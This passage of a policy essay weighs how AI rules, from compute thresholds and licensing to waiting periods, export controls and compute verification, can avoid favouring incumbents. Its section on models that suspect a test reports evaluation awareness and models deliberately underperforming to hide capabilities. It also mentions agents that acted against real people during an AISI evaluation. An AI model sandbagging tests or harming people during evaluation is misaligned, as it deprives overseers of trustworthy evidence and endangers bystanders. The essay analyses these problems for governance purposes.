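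Researchers disagree enough to make errors of this size likely. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data available in each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used just 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so there may be no single rate for legislators to write into law.

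The formula also lets its drafters choose a rate, not just a starting number, which raises its VC dimension from 1 to 2. If one company trains a large model in 2027 and another trains a smaller one in 2028, the drafters could pick a starting number and rate that bind either company alone, both or neither. But they would have to know years ahead who was going to train what, so a published formula is much safer than letting an official change the number after seeing everyone's plans.

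Legislators could copy Bitcoin more closely by adding feedback. Each year, they could reset the threshold to the least compute anyone had used to reach a fixed score on an agreed set of tests. A limit on each year's change would prevent one odd result from moving the threshold too far. However, companies usually keep their compute secret, and a developer that revealed an unusually efficient model would lower the threshold for itself. Bitcoin miners have no such reason to hide their speed, since they must publish their blocks to collect the reward. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so the tests would also need replacing.

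A different formula could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the biggest company could exempt its rivals from the law by training a larger model. If the largest run grew from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, every model between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ would drop out of scope, even though none of them had become safer.

### Measuring the model before anyone tests it

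In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This measure automatically accounts for better data and algorithms, which lower the loss just as more chips do. He wants "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

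The same data show the risk of fixing a rate in advance. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and 机器之心 puts OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about seventeen months at the old pace, or about eleven weeks at the new one.

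Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. On 机器之心's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149). A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

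Outsiders would also struggle to compare companies. Models break text into pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two models each have a loss of 1.2 per word, but one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character. But OpenAI calculates its published figures on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. A shared limit would need a shared set of texts that no developer had trained on.

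### Who chooses the tests and the cut-offs?

Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and its share of the work of developing new AI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This combination would probably track danger better than any compute threshold, but it requires far more decisions.

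A capability threshold depends on several choices about testing. If a law covers any model that can "carry out a serious cyberattack", somebody has to choose the tasks, the tools and time the model gets, and the passing score. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts at a task has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If the cut-off is a 50 percent chance of at least one success, the law covers this model when testers allow twenty attempts but not when they allow one.

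Many current capability thresholds are voluntary, and the companies that follow them also write them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a rival can't be sure of that. A developer that can revise its own threshold shouldn't expect others to treat that threshold as neutral.

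A public body could choose the test tasks instead. If it published them beforehand, developers could train their models on them, but if it kept them secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had given one company an easier test. The body could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks before testing and the tasks themselves once they are out of use. Anyone could then confirm that it hadn't changed the tasks for a particular company, though they would still have to trust its choice of tasks.

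Close results would cause disputes even under a fair test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its cut-off at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it. Compute can be uncertain too, but a developer can at least recount it from its own records.

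The evidence may also have to stay private. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one factor a capability threshold might depend on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

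Testing can even stop. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents acted against real people during an evaluation, an incident it reported in August 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of its work around the start of October. A law that relies on such tests has to specify what happens to new models in the meantime. Allowing them all would favor a company that happens to finish a model during a pause, while blocking them all would penalize that company for the tester's problems.

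### Models that suspect a test

Capability tests rely on the model trying its best, which is becoming a less safe assumption because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. As cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's investigations found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models.

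A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits, investigators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. According to cheema, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

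These audits mostly examine how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold depends on what it can do. If a model deliberately performs badly, its behavior can hide its capabilities. Anthropic's August report lists this kind of uncertainty among its limitations, under the heading "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

The effect on a regulator can be large even if few models hold back. Suppose a regulator thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous skill, and a test detects the skill in 90 percent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the skill drops to about 9 percent. But if a third of the models with the skill recognise the test and hide what they can do, the test detects the skill in only 60 percent of the models that have it. The chance that a model has the skill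 when the test finds nothing is then about 29 percent.

Test results showing that a model can do something dangerous remain convincing, since a model can't easily fake a skill it lacks, but results showing that it can't are becoming less reliable because a model may underperform when it detects a test. A capability threshold is therefore better at bringing models under a law than at exempting them, and developers can't rely on a good test result to prove that a model is exempt. A compute threshold avoids this problem because a model's behavior during testing doesn't change the number of operations used to train it.

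### Which rule each threshold gives up

| Threshold | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | Efficacy, as algorithms improve |
| Compute, updated by officials | Stability |
| Compute, falling at a rate set in advance | Efficacy, if the assumed rate is wrong |
| Compute, adjusted by yearly measurements | Simplicity, and open checking while companies keep their compute secret |
| Pretraining loss | Open checking, and efficacy against reinforcement learning |
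| Capability tests | Simplicity and open checking; stability too, when the tests change |

None of these thresholds needs to name a company, so all of them can meet Buterin's first rule on paper. A fixed amount of compute comes closest to meeting all four rules, but its weakness is efficacy. As Buterin warns in the case of patents, a neutral rule can still work badly.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. A threshold that triggers a ban, like the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, leaves much less room for error than one that only requires a developer to file a report. Legislators can set a reporting threshold well below the level that worries them, because catching a harmless model does little harm. Regulators can then use capability tests to decide whether a reported model needs stricter treatment, provided that the developer can appeal. Heim and Koessler proposed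 something close to this two-stage approach in 2024, and the drift since then is a reason to lower the number rather than abandon the two stages.

The legislature should also have to vote on the threshold again after about two years. At a sixfold gain each year, algorithms would be 36 times more efficient by then. If legislators failed to agree, the threshold could fall by an amount already written into the law. The rule might then be somewhat inaccurate, but opponents could not gain an exemption by stalling, as they could if the threshold expired.

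## Can licensing avoid favouring incumbents and governments?

Under a licensing regime, a threshold determines only which models a regulator reviews. An official must then approve or refuse each one, and every decision is about a named company. A licensing law therefore can't satisfy the rule against named parties as fully as a numerical cap can. At best, it can keep names out of the criteria and give officials little discretion to treat particular companies differently.

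An AI licence could end up working like a driving licence or like a taxi permit. Driving licences do well at avoiding favouritism towards incumbents and governments, because everyone takes the same test and a driver who passes doesn't use up a place that somebody else needs. But if a city issues a fixed number of taxi permits, every holder has a reason to lobby against new ones.

### What an official can hold up

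Approval before training is the most cautious form of licensing, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that hasn't been trained. But officials can judge only a plan. Approval before release lets them test the model itself, though by then the company may already be using it internally. A mandatory waiting period makes companies wait but doesn't require approval. An export licence controls where chips or models may go.

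Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards a more cautious position. In June 2026 he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would apply earlier, to the training of models.

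Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for AI rules (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A "speed limit" would keep new models from improving their successors too quickly, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

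The government could stop a release or a training run that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this power and the rule on pace together "something close to a license to train". He notes that an agency could stop a model it judged too capable for its safeguards, even if no danger was imminent.

### The part that runs by rule

The speed limit is the most rule-like part of the plan. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. The wait is easy to measure and is the same length for small and large companies.

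Somebody would still have to judge whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could still lengthen the wait substantially. If the agency could do so for one model at a time, the waiting period would become a licence, so the law should require any extension to apply to every covered model.

The law also needs to specify which models a new model must surpass before its developer has to wait to use it. Suppose a newcomer trains a model that only matches one the leader has used for months. The newcomer must wait if the law compares the model with the newcomer's own earlier models, but can use it immediately if the law compares it with the best model that has already completed a wait. The second version helps smaller companies catch up and still delays anyone who trains a more capable model.

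annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a version that leaves officials even less to decide. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the clock starts. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, but only to respond to a specific incident, and a public body would soon have to confirm or revoke the exception.

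The drawback is that a waiting period would do little to slow AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, also using the AI Futures Project's modelling, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

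These estimates aren't independent, and both are very uncertain. Amodei hoped that pacing would provide "an extra year or two". In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay, compared with about 2.6 for a 14-day wait. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a year's delay would take a wait of about 174 days. A six-month wait would be just as neutral as a two-month one, so legislators who want more safety could lengthen the wait before giving officials more discretion.

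### The part that runs by judgement

The power to block a model depends on what counts as an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. A good process can show who made a decision and why, but it can't make up for missing measurements of risk.

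In September Amodei suggested a more rule-like way to control the industry's pace, either by limiting the compute that companies spend on research or by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers the capability threshold because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the compute limit. The compute limit also does better on Buterin's test, because an agency that rewards good safeguards has to decide whose safeguards are good. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and might expect to do well in that comparison.

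OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh points out that they don't say who would enforce them. Even without government involvement, limits agreed among the leading companies wouldn't be neutral, because a company that started next year would have had no part in the negotiations.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that safety rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

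Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, but Sacks's main complaint is that large companies support costly rules because those rules hurt smaller rivals more. This can happen even when the regulator is honest. Licensing is open to both problems, but they need different remedies, since a better appeals process won't help a start-up that can't afford to apply.

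The companies have given some support to Sacks's argument. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A law like that requires little new work from established companies, while a newcomer has to build the same procedures from scratch. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Timothy Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

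In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and he expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP he associated with the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

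Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which weakened that comparison. Some frontier models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Sacks is right, though, that start-ups can reach it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1,000 H100 chips for a year if they average a third of their top speed. At $2 an hour to rent each chip, the run costs about $17.5 million.

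The law can address his point about custom models fairly simply, by counting only the compute a company adds when it adapts an existing model. That is usually very little, so the company would be exempt. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines similarly treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider generally only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. VandeHei and Allen report the opposing worry that small models can also be dangerous, particularly if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

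According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability was also Buterin's first choice, and it requires nobody's permission in advance. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company that causes a catastrophe can't pay for it. Amodei wants both liability and an approval regime. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that complying with AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This matters for neutrality because a licence with legal immunity would be a valuable privilege for whoever got one first.

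### What Europe's privacy law did to small companies

The best evidence on fixed costs comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) compares which outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 popular websites used for European visitors before and after that date.

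A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these vendors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, measured as the sum of the squares of their market shares, which gives large vendors more weight. Much of the increase came from Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

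Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store, they estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

The GDPR named no company and required no general licence, yet for a time it helped the largest firms. One likely reason is that customers saw a big vendor as the safer legal choice. A bank choosing an AI supplier might likewise see a company that already holds a licence as safer.

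However, the law covered a vast number of businesses, whereas a frontier licence might cover about five. A licence can't drive out thousands of small developers, because they don't build frontier models. The figure for new apps is more worrying for AI, because a licence could discourage the company that would have become the sixth. Nobody would see that loss, and the licensed companies would have no reason to point it out.

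Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, answers Sacks's jibe about a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American office that issues driving licences) by pointing out that many industries thrive under safety regulation. This is a good reply to the fear that licensing would ruin the industry, but a weaker reply to the concern that it would keep out newcomers, since an industry can thrive with very few companies. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, though the cost of designing an airliner probably explains this more than certification does.

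### Do revenue floors breach neutrality?

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on covered developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Two developers with identical models can therefore have different duties.

This is unequal on purpose, but it doesn't target anyone in the way Buterin feared. Any company can grow into the class, and outsiders can often check revenue. Treating companies unequally also offsets an inequality that a uniform rule would create. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes up 10 percent of the budget of a company that spends $50 million, but 0.1 percent for one that spends $5 billion.

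A revenue floor makes the rule more complicated because it gives drafters a second number to adjust. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that details such as definitions and scope have often been obstacles to legislation, and that American states and foreign governments still disagree about them.

The more serious problem is that revenue doesn't measure danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a larger model than anyone else and stay below the floor. A revenue floor is therefore fair for duties that are mostly paperwork, but not for the decision to block a model. The duties Anthropic has proposed for covered companies include naming a responsible executive and keeping old versions of safety plans for five years. A small company could skip those without much risk to the public, but its size shouldn't affect the decision to block a model that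 could help someone build a biological weapon.

It would be better to test every model above the threshold and charge developers according to their spending. In the example above, testing both companies' models costs $10 million in total. A levy of about 0.2 percent would collect roughly $100,000 from the small company and $9.9 million from the large one. The levy would also avoid the sudden jump in costs at $500 million of revenue. But the agency would then depend on its largest payer, so the legislature should fix the rate and require payment whether or not the agency approves the model.

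### Exemptions for armies and their suppliers

Legal texts confirm Buterin's complaint that governments exempt their own armed forces. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor gets the same exemption as an army. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes defence more directly: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

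The European exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its developer. If a contractor sells an exempt targeting system to a hospital chain for another use, the contractor comes under the Act for that use. This approach works tolerably well for a finished product with one purpose, but it would work badly for a licence to train. A general model has no single purpose during training, and the dangers Amodei wants to catch can arise before anyone uses it. A company with a defence contract could start a huge training run under the exemption and look for civilian customers afterwards.

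Amodei's principles, as Stanton and Lifland quote them, put the duties on "companies". A law with that wording would not cover government laboratories unless legislators added them. A more neutral law would give military projects a separate licensor with security clearance, hold them to the same criteria and waiting period as companies, and require the number of exceptions to be published each year. It would slow military projects, so governments would resist it.

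A government is also a large customer of the companies it would license. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a judge found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. If the government could also refuse a company permission to train models, it could make a much bigger threat and might never have to state it. The agency that grants licences should therefore have no part in buying AI, and the officials who buy it should have no say in licensing.

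### Export licences name countries openly

American chip controls deliberately treat countries differently. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes were largely barred. The Trump administration rescinded the rule four months later.

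In January 2026 the US Commerce Department loosened its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials had presumed they would refuse a licence, but under the new policy they decide case by case. One condition is that a company's sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales of that chip to American customers. An outsider with the sales figures could check whether a company met that condition, but not whether officials had decided its case fairly.

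Amodei wants to combine domestic regulation with strong controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and with a block on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. He supports three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. As introduced, the Overwatch bill would let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it reviews arms sales. It would check officials who were too generous with licences but not those who were too strict.

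He reasons that American companies can risk slowing down only if China can't catch up in the meantime. If he is right, an even-handed domestic law is feasible only with the controls in place. But the controls also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, just as the opposite policy would bring sales to Nvidia, whose chief executive has argued for it all year. China has no reason to regard the package as neutral, which may make it harder to negotiate a treaty that binds both countries.

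China has drafted export controls covering 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, dated 16 October, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The draft would therefore restrict developers who publish their models less than those who keep them secret, whereas Lambert expects American regulation to do the opposite.

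An export rule could be less partial if it set conditions instead of listing countries. For example, any buyer might qualify by accepting inspections and proving that its data centres were secure. China could then gain access, and an ally with poor security could lose it. But a hostile government might pass the inspection, receive the chips and later expel the inspectors, so the conditions would have to include some way of disabling the chips.

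### Binding the official who decides

Several ordinary legal devices can limit a licensor's discretion, and each gives up some safety.

| Device | How it limits favouritism | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Officials can refuse only for reasons announced beforehand | Nobody can easily stop a danger that the criteria missed |
| Automatic approval after a deadline | Officials can't block a company by doing nothing | A busy agency lets untested models through |
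| Written reasons | Later applicants can demand the same treatment | The reasons may show people how to misuse a model |
| Appeal | A court can reverse a biased refusal | A judge may let through a dangerous model |
| Licences that expire | Early approval doesn't become a permanent privilege | Testers spend time on old models |

Automatic approval is the riskiest option. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished in time, so a shortage of staff at CAISI would weaken the requirement.

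Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and the agency has one team that needs three weeks per model. The team can examine about 17 of the 30, so 13 would be released unexamined. Companies would soon learn to submit their models when the queue was longest. A second team would raise capacity to about 34 a year, which is enough on average but not if ten models arrive in the same month.

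Refusing a model whenever the agency misses its deadline would be safer than approving it, but it would let the agency stop a company by ignoring its application. The default could depend on the model. If a new model is no more capable than one the agency has already approved, and has equally strong safeguards, it would be approved when the deadline passes. If it is more capable, the company would have to wait, and the agency would have to explain the delay to the legislature. This would help newcomers who are catching up more than it helps the leader. Open-weight developers would gain less, since they often can't match a closed model's safeguards.

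Publishing the reasons for a decision takes officials little effort. If they must also follow those reasons in later cases, then when they favour one company, its rivals can claim the same treatment. The June order against Anthropic's models gave no details of the security concern, so no other company could tell whether its own models had the same fault. The agency can keep the dangerous details in a confidential annex and show it to the developer and the court.

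The hard question for appeals is whether a developer can release the model while the case is pending. Releasing it would defeat the purpose of the refusal, particularly for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. But a full ruling can take months, as it did in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The law could keep the model blocked and require a court to rule within, say, thirty days, though judges would then have less time to understand the evidence and would probably defer to the agency more often.

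Each licence can have an expiry date, as can the whole scheme. If licences lasted a year, an established company would have to pass the current tests to keep selling an old model, just as a newcomer would to start selling a new one. If licences didn't expire, stricter standards would protect companies approved under the old ones. Renewals would add to the agency's queue, so a separate team would need to handle them. Expiry dates would also have little effect on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

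## Can outsiders check an inspection regime?

A 60-day wait before using a new model, or a cap on compute, does little if a company can secretly ignore it. Inspectors have to look inside the data centre, and under Buterin's second rule, open and checkable execution, outsiders must be able to check the inspectors. This is hard because an AI data centre holds trade secrets, customers' conversations and sometimes military work, and its owner won't let just anyone in.

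An inspection regime has to convince three audiences of different things. The inspector has to find out what the machines are doing. A rival, such as a competing company or the other government in a treaty, wants to know whether it is the only one keeping to the limit. The public wants to know whether the inspectors treat everyone alike. Evidence that satisfies the inspector may never reach the rival, and even if it satisfies both, the public may never see it.

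*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) identifies the main obstacle as the transparency-security tradeoff, in which governments believe that the openness needed to prove compliance would make them less secure. Most verification research studies how to prove compliance to a rival government without giving away secrets, and is much less useful to ordinary citizens who want to check compliance themselves.

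### Counting and locating chips

The simplest method is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study for MIRI, describes inspectors who visit a data centre, count its chips and set up cameras to check that the chips stay there. Governments could start almost immediately, because inspectors would need permission to enter but no new technology.

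Inspectors also need to know how many chips they should find. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so its records are a good starting point. But a small gap can matter. Suppose the records show that a country bought a million H100s and inspectors find 985,000. The missing 15,000 may be broken, smuggled or hidden. Running at a third of their top speed, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than the threshold in California's law.

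Chips could also report their own location. A chip answers messages from servers in several known places and signs each answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if an answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Combining the limits from several servers gives a rough position. An owner who delays the answers can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer.

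An owner who extracts a chip's key can fake its location reports by putting the key in another machine, and then send the chip anywhere. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the study warns that current chip security wouldn't stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. If engineers can fix the problem, location reports would be a less intrusive alternative to visits, because they reveal only roughly where a chip is.

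### Checking what the chips compute

A chip in the right building may still be used for forbidden work. To rule this out, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do, verifiers confirm that the register is accurate, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned training run.

The register has to be nearly complete to rule out a single banned run. MIRI's draft treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size takes about 876,000 H100-hours if the chips run at a third of their top speed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so the register would have to account for more than 99 percent of them. For a data centre ten times as large, it would have to account for more than 99.9 percent.

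Verifiers can test the register by re-running samples of the training it records. While a model trains, the data centre saves a snapshot at regular intervals and gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, along with fingerprints of the code and data. The fingerprints don't reveal the files, but any later change to a file would show. The verifier picks some intervals at random. A computer that both sides trust checks the files for those intervals against the fingerprints, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the next snapshot.

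If 1 percent of the intervals are false, checking 300 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. For a run with 10,000 intervals, that means repeating 3 percent of the work. The hard part is getting a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". One proposal is a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together.

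Hardware could do some of this checking. In a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can compare the chip's memory with the work its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it can't be done at all.

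A cruder device would restrict the flow of data. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run across many such groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It is probably the best hardware option for a government that wants one soon.

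### Proving compliance without showing the data

Human inspectors remember what they see, so a company or an army has good reason to keep them out. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a way to replace some inspectors with code. A company and a regulator agree on a program, and both read it line by line. The program runs on the company's private data inside protected hardware. The regulator receives only the result, with evidence that the agreed program ran on the right data.

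The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange, in which more than one organisation kept its data private. It relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets because it wasn't designed to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

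Anyone with a laptop can check a zero-knowledge proof without having to trust a chip's manufacturer. However, producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, which makes it impractical for a whole frontier training run. It is better suited to simple sums. For example, a company could prove that the research hours in its log total less than a legal cap without revealing any entry. The proof would be valid even if the entries were false, so somebody would still have to compare the log with how the machines were actually used.

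| Method | What a rival can confirm | What the public can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | The number of chips, if its own people may enter | A published total, on the inspectors' word |
| Location reports | Each chip's rough position, if the keys are safe | The same, if governments publish the reports |
| Re-running samples | That the declared work took place, if it trusts the computer | That somebody ran a check |
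| Hardware beside the chip | That the chip obeys the rule, if it helped to audit the design | Very little, since few people can examine a chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the sum is correct | That the sum is correct |

### What works now

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Detailed rules for AI weapons would still be hard to verify after those five years. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used.

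Progress since then has been slow. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, offers a first design that still needs criticism on paper before anyone can attack it in a laboratory. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged on 1 December in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools still weren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and using inspectors and satellites to confirm it, until better tools allowed them to reopen.

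The crudest limit, shutting data centres down, is the easiest to check. A data centre that draws no power isn't training anything, and a rival can confirm this without seeing any code. A limit that allows medical research and customer service but forbids training a stronger model would do far less economic damage, but checking it relies on methods that don't fully exist yet. Governments that want a limit soon may have to choose between a shutdown that others can verify and a less damaging limit that others have to take on trust.

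### A plan to publish how companies use their compute

Auditors can check more within one country, because companies must obey the law and are less able than governments to defeat an inspection. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and let an outside auditor check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out four steps.

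First, each company logs every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, who ran the job, and details such as the model and data involved. It then converts the hours into a common unit and classifies each job, with AI doing some of the sorting and people the rest. The main question is whether a job is "capabilities" work, which helps make AI more capable. The company then publishes each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the errors and short descriptions of about 30 other projects chosen at random. Finally, the auditor verifies the disclosure.

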